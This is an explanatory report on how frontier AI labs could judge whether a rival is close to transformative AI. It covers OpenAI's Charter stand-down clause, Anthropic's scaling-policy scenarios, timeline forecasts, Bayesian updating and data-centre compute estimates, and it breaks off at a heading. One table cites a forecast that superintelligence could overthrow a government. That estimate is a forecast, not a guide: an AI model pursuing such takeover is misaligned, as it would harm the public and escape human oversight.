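# What evidence could show that a competing AI lab is close to transformative AI

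## Promises to stand down and what they require a lab to know

A few companies, called frontier labs, train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. These labs are approaching transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A race to get there first could leave too little time for safety work. With that danger in mind, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published promises to stop competing, slow down, help a rival or raise their own safety standards if stated conditions, called triggers, are met. The triggers depend on what other labs are doing, so a lab that means to keep its promise has to judge its competitors from outside.

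### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The older promise is in OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles published in 2018. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition concerns what a system can do, whereas "transformative" refers to the resulting effects on the world. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

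OpenAI promised in its Charter to drop out of the race if a suitable competitor got ahead, because it was concerned about late-stage development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Yet in the same Charter it held that it must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

To apply the clause, OpenAI would have to estimate how soon a rival will build AGI. It would have to make the same estimate about itself, since the clause covers only a rival that gets close "before we do". A better-than-even chance is a forecast, and well-informed people can disagree about it even when they have the same facts. OpenAI would also have to decide whether the rival is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", which the Charter does not define. It is unclear who at OpenAI would make these decisions or what standard of evidence they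 would use. The case-by-case agreements could set a much stricter trigger than the example, but negotiating one would let OpenAI ask the rival for evidence that outsiders don't normally see.

In April 2026 OpenAI issued a new set of five principles that does not include the clause. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote that he expected periods when the company would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is much weaker than the Charter because it is an expectation rather than a commitment, OpenAI could keep competing throughout, and it does not depend on any particular rival's position.

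Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That may be right in practice, but the documents don't establish it. Altman neither mentioned nor repealed the Charter, and it was still on OpenAI's website, clause included, on June 24, 2026. Three weeks earlier, in its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) had described its work as guided by the five new principles. So in June the company was displaying two statements of principle, only one of which included the promise. The clause's status in December 2026 is uncertain. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but gave no reason for leaving out the clause.

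OpenAI's more recent talk of restraint takes a different form. In September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). On November 30 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered a starting point for shared safety standards. The same day, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, can get relative to people (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Such limits depend on the gap between machines and humans, so OpenAI could apply them without knowing anything about a competitor.

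### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic's promises are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. They replaced a stricter commitment in the policy's first version, from September 2023. That version set out capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

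That policy took rivals into account only in an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the clause's history. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent. The second, broader version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, although many people had understood the pause as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them.

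On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pause commitment. Its main argument is that the level of risk depends on every developer. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that this is a real problem, and they prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have shown credibly that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a published report that risk is too high will not get the same reaction.

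The change in Anthropic's default matters most for the problem of judging rivals. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could relax them on evidence that a competitor was careless. It now starts from a lower level, without lowering the safeguards it already has, and adopts stronger ones if it has a clear lead or if other companies do the same. So when Anthropic lacks evidence about its rivals, the looser rule now applies instead of the strict one.

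### The three scenarios

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect on July 8, 2026. Its Appendix A contains the commitments related to competitors, in three scenarios.

| Scenario | Evidence that Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
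| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors who have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk | To meet or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can assess it, and to delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's own, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying anything |

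Both scenarios that involve delay depend on the term "highly capable". Anthropic applies it to a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it is able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained without significant AI help, automation is a plausible main cause, and further acceleration looks likely.

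Doubling here means making two years' worth of progress in one year. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double speed would then bring a scale-up of about 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because it might not double progress.

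Anthropic finds this definition hard to apply even to itself. It reworked the definition in April and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) had reported on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier, lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic made those judgements with full access to the model and the people who built it, which it would not have for a competitor's model.

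A lab might not even know that a rival's model exists, because labs train and use models that they have not released. Anthropic requires its own risk reports to cover any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, so it evidently thinks that a lab could have such a model before the public sees it. It is also hard for outsiders to observe when a lab starts work on a new model, because pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, takes place inside the company's data centres. Outsiders know that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it.

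Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often know too little to tell whether a scenario applies, and that it will then have to rely on its own judgement. The policy gives no figure for "clear" or "strong" evidence and no number of months for "soon". However, if Anthropic finds that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and goes ahead partly because other companies' systems pose risks anyway, its risk report must set out what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the report, and an outside reviewer must examine it if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

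### Opposite burdens of proof

Under its clause, OpenAI would have to show that a rival is close, and good evidence about a single lab could be enough. Anthropic's "in the lead" scenario would require showing that no rival is close. This looks much harder, because Anthropic would need good evidence about every lab that might be close, including those that publish little. A lab's silence is weak evidence, because the lab may have nothing to show or a great deal to hide.

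With poor evidence, both companies carry on. OpenAI keeps competing because it has no proof that another lab is close to transformative AI, and Anthropic has no duty to delay because it has no proof that every other lab is far from it. Anthropic also needs clear evidence of a lead before it must delay, but it can end the delay as soon as it stops believing it has that lead.

Anthropic's scenarios also leave a gap. If a rival is about to build a highly capable model and its safety measures are weak or unknown, neither promise of delay applies, because Anthropic is not in the lead and cannot say that all its competitors are careful. This seems deliberate, since Anthropic described exactly this situation when it explained why it would no longer bind itself alone. The company clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and in the appendix it says it will "strongly consider"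 pausing in cases the scenarios do not cover. Rivals and the public cannot hold it to these statements as they could to a promise to delay.

Amodei (2026) takes a similar position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the field to slow down but considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic's recent steps fit this position. They include the later start to pretraining and, as Landymore reports, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Both are far easier to carry out than the commitments in Appendix A because they don't require Anthropic to know anything about its competitors.

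The promises also give rivals reasons to mislead. A lab that wanted OpenAI's assistance would gain by looking closer to AGI than it is, while one that wanted Anthropic to hold back would gain by looking further behind or more careful than it is.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known to have made a comparable promise, though a company's safety framework could contain one that has gone unnoticed. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's policy. In March 2026 they welcomed Anthropic's commitment to match a competitor's better safeguards and encouraged other companies to make similar commitments. This suggests that such commitments were rare at the time, though some may have existed.

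*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the current home of xAI, in September 2026, accusing them of having agreed to slow AI down. The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, and their allegation is poor evidence that Google or xAI promised anyone anything. Such promises do carry a legal risk, however. The Sherman Act is the main US law against agreements that restrain competition, and a lab that agrees with a rival to stop competing is an obvious target. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

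### What a lab would have to establish

To act on promises like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, a lab would have to establish four things about a rival:

1. Its closeness, meaning how soon it is likely to reach transformative AI, whatever the other labs do. OpenAI's two-year trigger is a claim about closeness, and so is Anthropic's condition that a competitor "will soon develop" a highly capable model.
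2. The lead, or how far one lab is ahead of another, in months where possible. Two labs can both be close with almost nothing between them, in which case Anthropic's "in the lead" scenario does not apply to either.
3. The rival's safety culture. OpenAI would help only a safety-conscious project, and Anthropic will match its competitors' precautions only if it can tell what they are.
4. Whether anyone can check what the rival says about itself. Most of the relevant facts are inside the rival company, which may have reasons to shade them. Anthropic's own hope is that developers who put safety first will also "invest in legible demonstrations" that they are doing so.

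## What "close" means and what counts as evidence

How close a lab is to AGI is different from how far ahead it is of its competitors. A lab with a two-year lead is not close if it needs another ten years to build AGI, while a lab two months behind the front-runner is very close if both will probably finish within a year.

If OpenAI stopped competing with Lab A, it would give up about ten years of work, and the lead could change several times in that period. If it ignored Lab B because Lab B was in second place, it would keep racing under the conditions it worried about in its Charter, with little time left for safety work. It might not know which lab was in second place, because a two-month gap is probably smaller than the error in any outsider's estimate.

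OpenAI's Charter leaves open whether a rival must be ahead of OpenAI to qualify. Read strictly, "before we do" means the rival must get close to AGI before OpenAI gets close. Read more loosely, it means the rival must get close before OpenAI has built AGI, so Lab B qualifies even if it is behind OpenAI. The two-year example trigger fits the looser reading better because it doesn't mention OpenAI's own position.

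Months are also an unstable unit for measuring a lead. If AI doubles the pace of research, a two-month lead represents as much progress as a four-month lead did before. This matters for Anthropic because its duty to delay ends when it no longer believes its lead is significant.

### The date depends on the goal

A lab can be close to one goal and far from another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three stages that forecasters often treat as one. First a capability exists, probably only inside the company that developed it. Then it comes into wide use, and later it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the capability and economists the effects. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore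 both be right.

A hypothetical lab's models will take over all its research in late 2027, outperform people at most paid work in 2030 and transform the economy in the 2040s. In December 2026, the lab is a year from Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, more than three years from AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it, and at least thirteen years from transformative AI. Only automated research falls within the Charter's two-year window, and the Charter has no trigger for it.

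Those dates are invented, and the real gaps could be much shorter. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. They add that capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

Changing the question can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates now look outdated, but the 69-year gap is a good reason to ask what a forecaster means before using the forecast.

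A commercial definition gives another date. According to Tech Trenches, a blog citing press accounts, OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. A company could pass that test with a popular product that still can't do most jobs. It could also have a system that does nearly all of them but earns nothing yet because it hasn't been released.

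For a stand-down commitment, the capability matters most, because a lab that waits for its rival's AI to show up in productivity statistics will probably decide years too late. But a new capability is also the hardest thing for outsiders to see.

### What forecasters expected in November 2026

Before weighing evidence about a particular rival, a lab needs a starting estimate, called a prior. Published forecasts are a reasonable source, and several appeared in November 2026.

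Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, use a superhuman AI researcher as their main milestone. They define it as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, explains why he no longer thinks, as he did earlier in the year, that superintelligence is most of a decade away. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he questioned Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, relays an estimate from Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's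 nonprofit foundation in September.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
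| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, and Christiano's estimate has the same condition. Lifland and colleagues got dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on which trend they extended and whether they allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

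Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems find far more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips, the resulting models find further improvements, and the cycle continues for a long time before it dies out. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to consider this very likely. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and that progress will probably accelerate a lot after that.

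Patel sides with the shorter forecasts because AI went from struggling with school mathematics competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. Patel answers that AI research depends less on these abilities than mathematics does, because a lab mostly wants to know whether a training method works, and it can test that. This reply is good for the parts of research with quick, clear results but weaker for the rest. Wiblin (2026) warned in July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that important, messy tasks in AI research could lag many years behind coding.

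The AI Futures Project's record shows errors in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Less than three months later, they shortened their forecasts sharply, mostly because of an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had assigned less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up research that much by November.

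Well-informed people's priors for AI better than any human expert by the end of 2028 ranged from about 20% to over 50%. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that this was not a huge difference, and it probably isn't for deciding whether society should prepare. But it can determine whether a promise takes effect if the promise requires better-than-even odds.

A lab would still have to adapt these figures to its question. Beating every expert is a higher bar than the Charter's definition of AGI, so the chance of meeting the Charter's definition by then should be higher. But the forecasts cover the whole field, and one rival's chance of success can't exceed the chance that any lab succeeds.

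### How much a signal should change the estimate

New evidence should move the prior by an amount that depends on its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the rival is close, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is not close. The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

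new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Say a lab begins with Erdil's 20%, which is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. It then learns that a rival has a huge new data centre running at full power. The lab judges that it would see this 60% of the time if the rival were close and 20% of the time if not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. How much any further evidence should change the lab's estimate depends on where that evidence comes from.

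| What the lab has learned | Odds | Probability that the rival is close |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| The data centre is at full power | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 43% |
| The same, and an unconnected leak with a ratio of 3 describes a very capable internal model | 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 | 69% |
| The same data centre, and an analyst's report with a ratio of 1.3, based mostly on pictures of it | 0.75 × 1.3 = 0.975 | 49% |

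On its own, the analyst's report might also have had a ratio of 3. But the lab already knows about the data centre, so it would expect such a report perhaps 78% of the time if the rival were close and 60% if it were not. Dividing 78 by 60 gives a ratio of 1.3. The lab's final estimate is 49%, just short of the Charter's better-than-even chance. If it had mistaken the report for independent evidence, its estimate would have been 69% and it would perhaps have stood down.

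It is easy to make this mistake with the November forecasts, because Lifland and colleagues relied on the same estimate of Anthropic's speed-up as Patel did, from the evaluation organisation METR. Someone who had already updated on METR's estimate should not update again by the full amount for each forecast. Surveys, prediction markets and computing models are also partly independent at most, since the people using them all watch the same new AI models come out. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates in all three as stronger evidence because they consider the methods independent.

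In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) proposed watching four kinds of indicator that AGI is approaching: research breakthroughs, product releases, use across the economy and financial markets. One striking model could move all four within weeks, since its release would lead investors to buy shares and businesses to adopt it. A lab that counted these as four separate signals would become far too confident that AGI was close.

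Impressive evidence can also have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May and growing extraordinarily fast. He takes this as a strong sign that customers get value from AI, but he thinks the industry might become profitable without superintelligence. Revenue might look much the same if AGI were ten years away and AI agents were merely very useful.

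A lab also has to count the absence of expected signals as evidence. Suppose it would see a leak 60% of the time if a rival were close and 20% of the time otherwise. It would then see no leak 40% of the time if the rival were close and 80% of the time otherwise. The absence of a leak therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which would lower the 43% estimate to 27%. A lab that counts only alarming news will raise its estimate over time even if nothing has changed.

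Deception weakens a signal by making it more common among labs that are not close. Suppose that labs close to AGI produce a convincing leak 60% of the time and labs far from it do so 20% of the time. If rivals hoping for OpenAI's help learn to stage such leaks, and the rate among far labs rises to 50%, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.2. A leak that would have raised a 20% prior to 43% then raises it only to 23%.

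These ratios are judgements, because nobody has seen enough labs build AGI to measure them. Writing them down still helps two people who disagree about a rival see whether they started from different priors or read the same signal differently. For example, a signal with a ratio of 3 raises a prior of 50% to 75%, and a prior of 10% to 25%.

### When the evidence is strong enough to act

How sure a lab should be depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that standing down would be right, which requires the rival to be careful as well as close. Let B be the benefit of standing down rightly and C the cost of standing down wrongly, both compared with carrying on. The lab gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so standing down is worthwhile on average if

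pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

If B and C are equal, the threshold is 50%, which matches the Charter's example. If B is twice C, the threshold falls to 33%, and the lab should act on the data centre evidence alone. If C is three times B, it rises to 75%, and even the independent leak isn't enough to justify acting.

A lab and the public have good reasons to put different numbers into this formula. Most of C falls on the lab, which would lose customers, investors and probably many of its staff. The revenue at stake is large. Wiblin reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were together on track for revenue of over $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. A lab that agreed terms with its rival could also face an antitrust claim like the one Stan describes. The public would lose a competitor, which might mean higher prices and slower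 improvements, but other companies would keep selling similar models.

B, by contrast, is shared by everyone. If standing down prevents a catastrophe, the lab's owners and employees receive only a small share of the benefit. A lab that considers only its own interests will therefore set a higher threshold than the public would.

OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit foundation with a charitable mission, which is supposed to correct for this. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the company's restructuring, argues that the correction is weak. Of the foundation's 11 board members, all but Christiano and Zico Kolter also sit on the company's board, where they would have to consider investors' returns. Nearly the same people would therefore be weighing both sets of stakes, though that doesn't prove they would decide wrongly.

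A lab can also arrive at a high threshold for unselfish reasons. If its leaders sincerely believe they are the most careful developers, they will think the world loses a great deal if they leave the race. Anthropic argued along these lines when it dropped its pause commitment. Outsiders should probably discount the argument somewhat, since every lab has an incentive to believe it about itself, but they can't dismiss it, because it will be true of at least one lab.

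B also depends on the state of the race. It is likely to be largest when two labs are almost level, since each then has the most to gain from skipping safety work. If three other labs are also level, one lab's withdrawal will only slightly reduce the pressure to do so.

Smaller steps need less evidence because they do less harm if they turn out to be mistaken. If a two-month delay would do nine times as much good if right as harm if wrong, a 10% chance of being right is enough. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set triggers for reassessment in advance and tie them to observable events, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks. A lab could set similar triggers for a rival's progress and attach a modest step to each. This would make it harder for its managers to raise the threshold once the evidence had come in and they had more to lose by standing down.

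### Has OpenAI's trigger already been met?

Some people argued publicly in 2026 that OpenAI's trigger has already been met and that it should now stop competing. The argument needs four premises:

1. The Charter's clause still binds OpenAI.
2. AGI is more likely than not within two years.
3. A rival has come close to it before OpenAI.
4. That rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious.

OpenAI has neither repealed the clause nor carried it over into its newer principles, so both sides can cite the company's own documents. The clause seems to commit OpenAI to more than negotiating, because it promises to "stop competing" and offers case-by-case agreements as a way to settle the details. OpenAI could still argue that it promised only to negotiate, since no such agreement is publicly known. It is fair to hold a company to a promise it has not withdrawn, although the promise may be unenforceable.

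The claim that AGI is near has become much easier to defend. It is probably true on Lifland and colleagues' figures and probably false on Erdil's. Supporters can also point to the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly invoked the arrival of AGI. Both companies profit from such talk, so it is weak evidence. Tech Trenches objects that OpenAI's launch materials did not show how the model meets the definition of AGI in the company's Charter.

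The September statements count against the premise about a rival because they concerned OpenAI's model. If OpenAI has reached AGI or is nearest to it, no competitor got there first. METR's estimate concerns a rival, Anthropic, but it can't show who is ahead without an equivalent estimate for OpenAI. On the strict reading of the clause, this premise is the weakest of the four. On the looser reading, a rival level with OpenAI or just behind it would be enough, so the premise is about as strong as the claim that AGI is near.

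Statements by the labs' own researchers challenge the last premise. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", Axios reports. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The objection is serious, but the Charter requires the project to be safety-conscious, which is possible without having solved alignment. If OpenAI insisted on a solution, the clause would be useless in the situation it was written for.

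Suppose someone accepts that the clause is binding and gives each of the other three premises a 60% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. OpenAI could correctly reply that its conditions have probably not all been met. But a member of the public might think the benefit of standing down when the conditions are met is four times the harm of standing down when they are not. That person's threshold is 20%, so they would still want OpenAI to stand down.

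## Chips, data centres and money

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest part of a rival lab's work to measure from outside. A lab can't easily hide the buildings full of chips it needs to train a new model, even if it keeps the model secret. Analysts can measure a single building fairly well, but they find it much harder to work out how much compute a particular lab has, and harder still to tell what the lab does with it.

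### How outsiders measure a data centre

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, the group finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite pictures. Its analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is a good guide to power use. The analysts count the cooling units and fans, measure the fans, and convert the results to megawatts with a statistical model fitted to hundreds of cooling products.

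Permits can help check estimates of a data centre's capacity. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air, and the application often includes the number of generators, the blueprints and the owner's name. Epoch AI's estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling for a Google building in Omaha almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit. But its analysts once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. They think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

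Epoch AI infers which chips are in a data centre from estimates of which company bought which chips and when, because pictures don't show this. It allows about three months between sale and use. Cloud contracts and company filings help establish who is paying, and occasionally a company discloses the number of chips.

One such disclosure closely matched an earlier outside estimate. In August 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2, a data centre that xAI was building in Memphis, Tennessee. It calculated that they could cool about 200 MW, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. In its later filing to go public, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, reported about 210 MW and 110,000 chips for the data centre's first stage.

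### From megawatts to a training run

Colossus 2 has since become the largest AI data centre in the world. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the analysts estimate that by June 2026 it had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power, which is the power that computers and networking equipment use, excluding the cooling itself. The next step is to divide by the power that each chip needs:

chips = IT power / (server power per chip × IT overhead)

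The site uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a server draws 1,833 W for each B200 and 1,944 W for each B300, or about 1,916 W on average if there are three B300s for every B200. IT overhead, which allows for networking and other equipment, is a factor of about 1.14.

Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that could do as many 8-bit operations per second. An H100 can do at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, and a B200 or B300 counts as about 2.53 H100s. A 100-day training run lasts 8.64 million seconds. No training run keeps its chips at maximum speed, so this calculation uses an average of 35% of the maximum, with a plausible range of 25–50%.

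| Step | Calculation | Best estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | From the cooling equipment | 850 MW | 610–1,190 MW |
| Chips | 850 MW / (1,916 W × 1.14) | 390,000 | 270,000–560,000 |
| H100-equivalents | × 2.53 | 980,000 | 690,000–1.4 million |
| Peak operations per second | × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1.4–2.8 × 10²¹ |
| Operations in 100 days | × 8.64 million × 35% | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 3.6–9.7 × 10²⁷ |

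The ranges assume that the errors at each step are independent. Most of the error comes from the power estimate and the chips' average speed. IT overhead could be from 1.00 to 1.35, but this makes little difference. Mistaking the type of chip would matter more. An analyst who thought the site used H100s would have underestimated its compute by about 40%.

SpaceX's filing implies at least 440,000 chips, so the estimate from the cooling equipment was about 12% too low. Epoch AI now relies on the filing and puts the site at 946 MW and 1.112 million H100-equivalents. On the same assumptions, the site could perform 6.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days.

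A larger uncertainty is who would do the training. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and their shares of it aren't public. A lab with a third of the site could do about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, which is below the range in the table.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026 Epoch AI used similar methods on one of China's largest AI data centres, which the chipmaker Huawei built in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined satellite pictures of three groups of nearly identical buildings. They excluded one group because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, which left four buildings with an estimated 286 MW of IT power. They concluded that three of the four were running, partly because they saw water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured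 blurs around moving fans. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also allows for empty racks and estimates that 170 MW is in use.

Cottier and Bye then estimated the number of chips at Horinger from Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay before installation. They got about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each worth around 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the weaker 910Bs. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, or between 3% and 13% given the uncertainty about Horinger alone.

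Horinger uses 18% as much power as Colossus 2, but Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. Comparing the two sites by power would therefore overestimate Horinger's relative computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

The 7% figure compares two sites and shouldn't be applied to two countries or two labs. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or twelve times Horinger, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A Chinese lab could therefore train a model on chips that a survey of Chinese data centres would miss. China's own chip supply is much tighter. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

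### How the frontier labs compare

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) contains estimates of the compute that five labs were using in December 2025.

| Lab | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
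| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI estimate is the best documented of the first four because OpenAI disclosed the power capacity it uses, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from its cloud spending gives almost the same result, 1.64 million. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, but Google rents many of them out and uses others for its own products.

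The figure for Anthropic comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic look small, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was an even smaller share of OpenAI's, at 42% ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion). Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips. It also estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, apparently built for Anthropic, had 470,000 H100-equivalents, which fits a total of over a million. OpenAI's estimate was therefore probably about right, but establishing even that required the memo, spending figures and an estimate of one campus's capacity.

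These figures were almost a year old in December 2026, and the order may have changed. OpenAI's compute had quadrupled in each of the two previous years, and Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single site doubles every seven months. Between May and October, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX, as Forlini reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

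### What a lab's total hides

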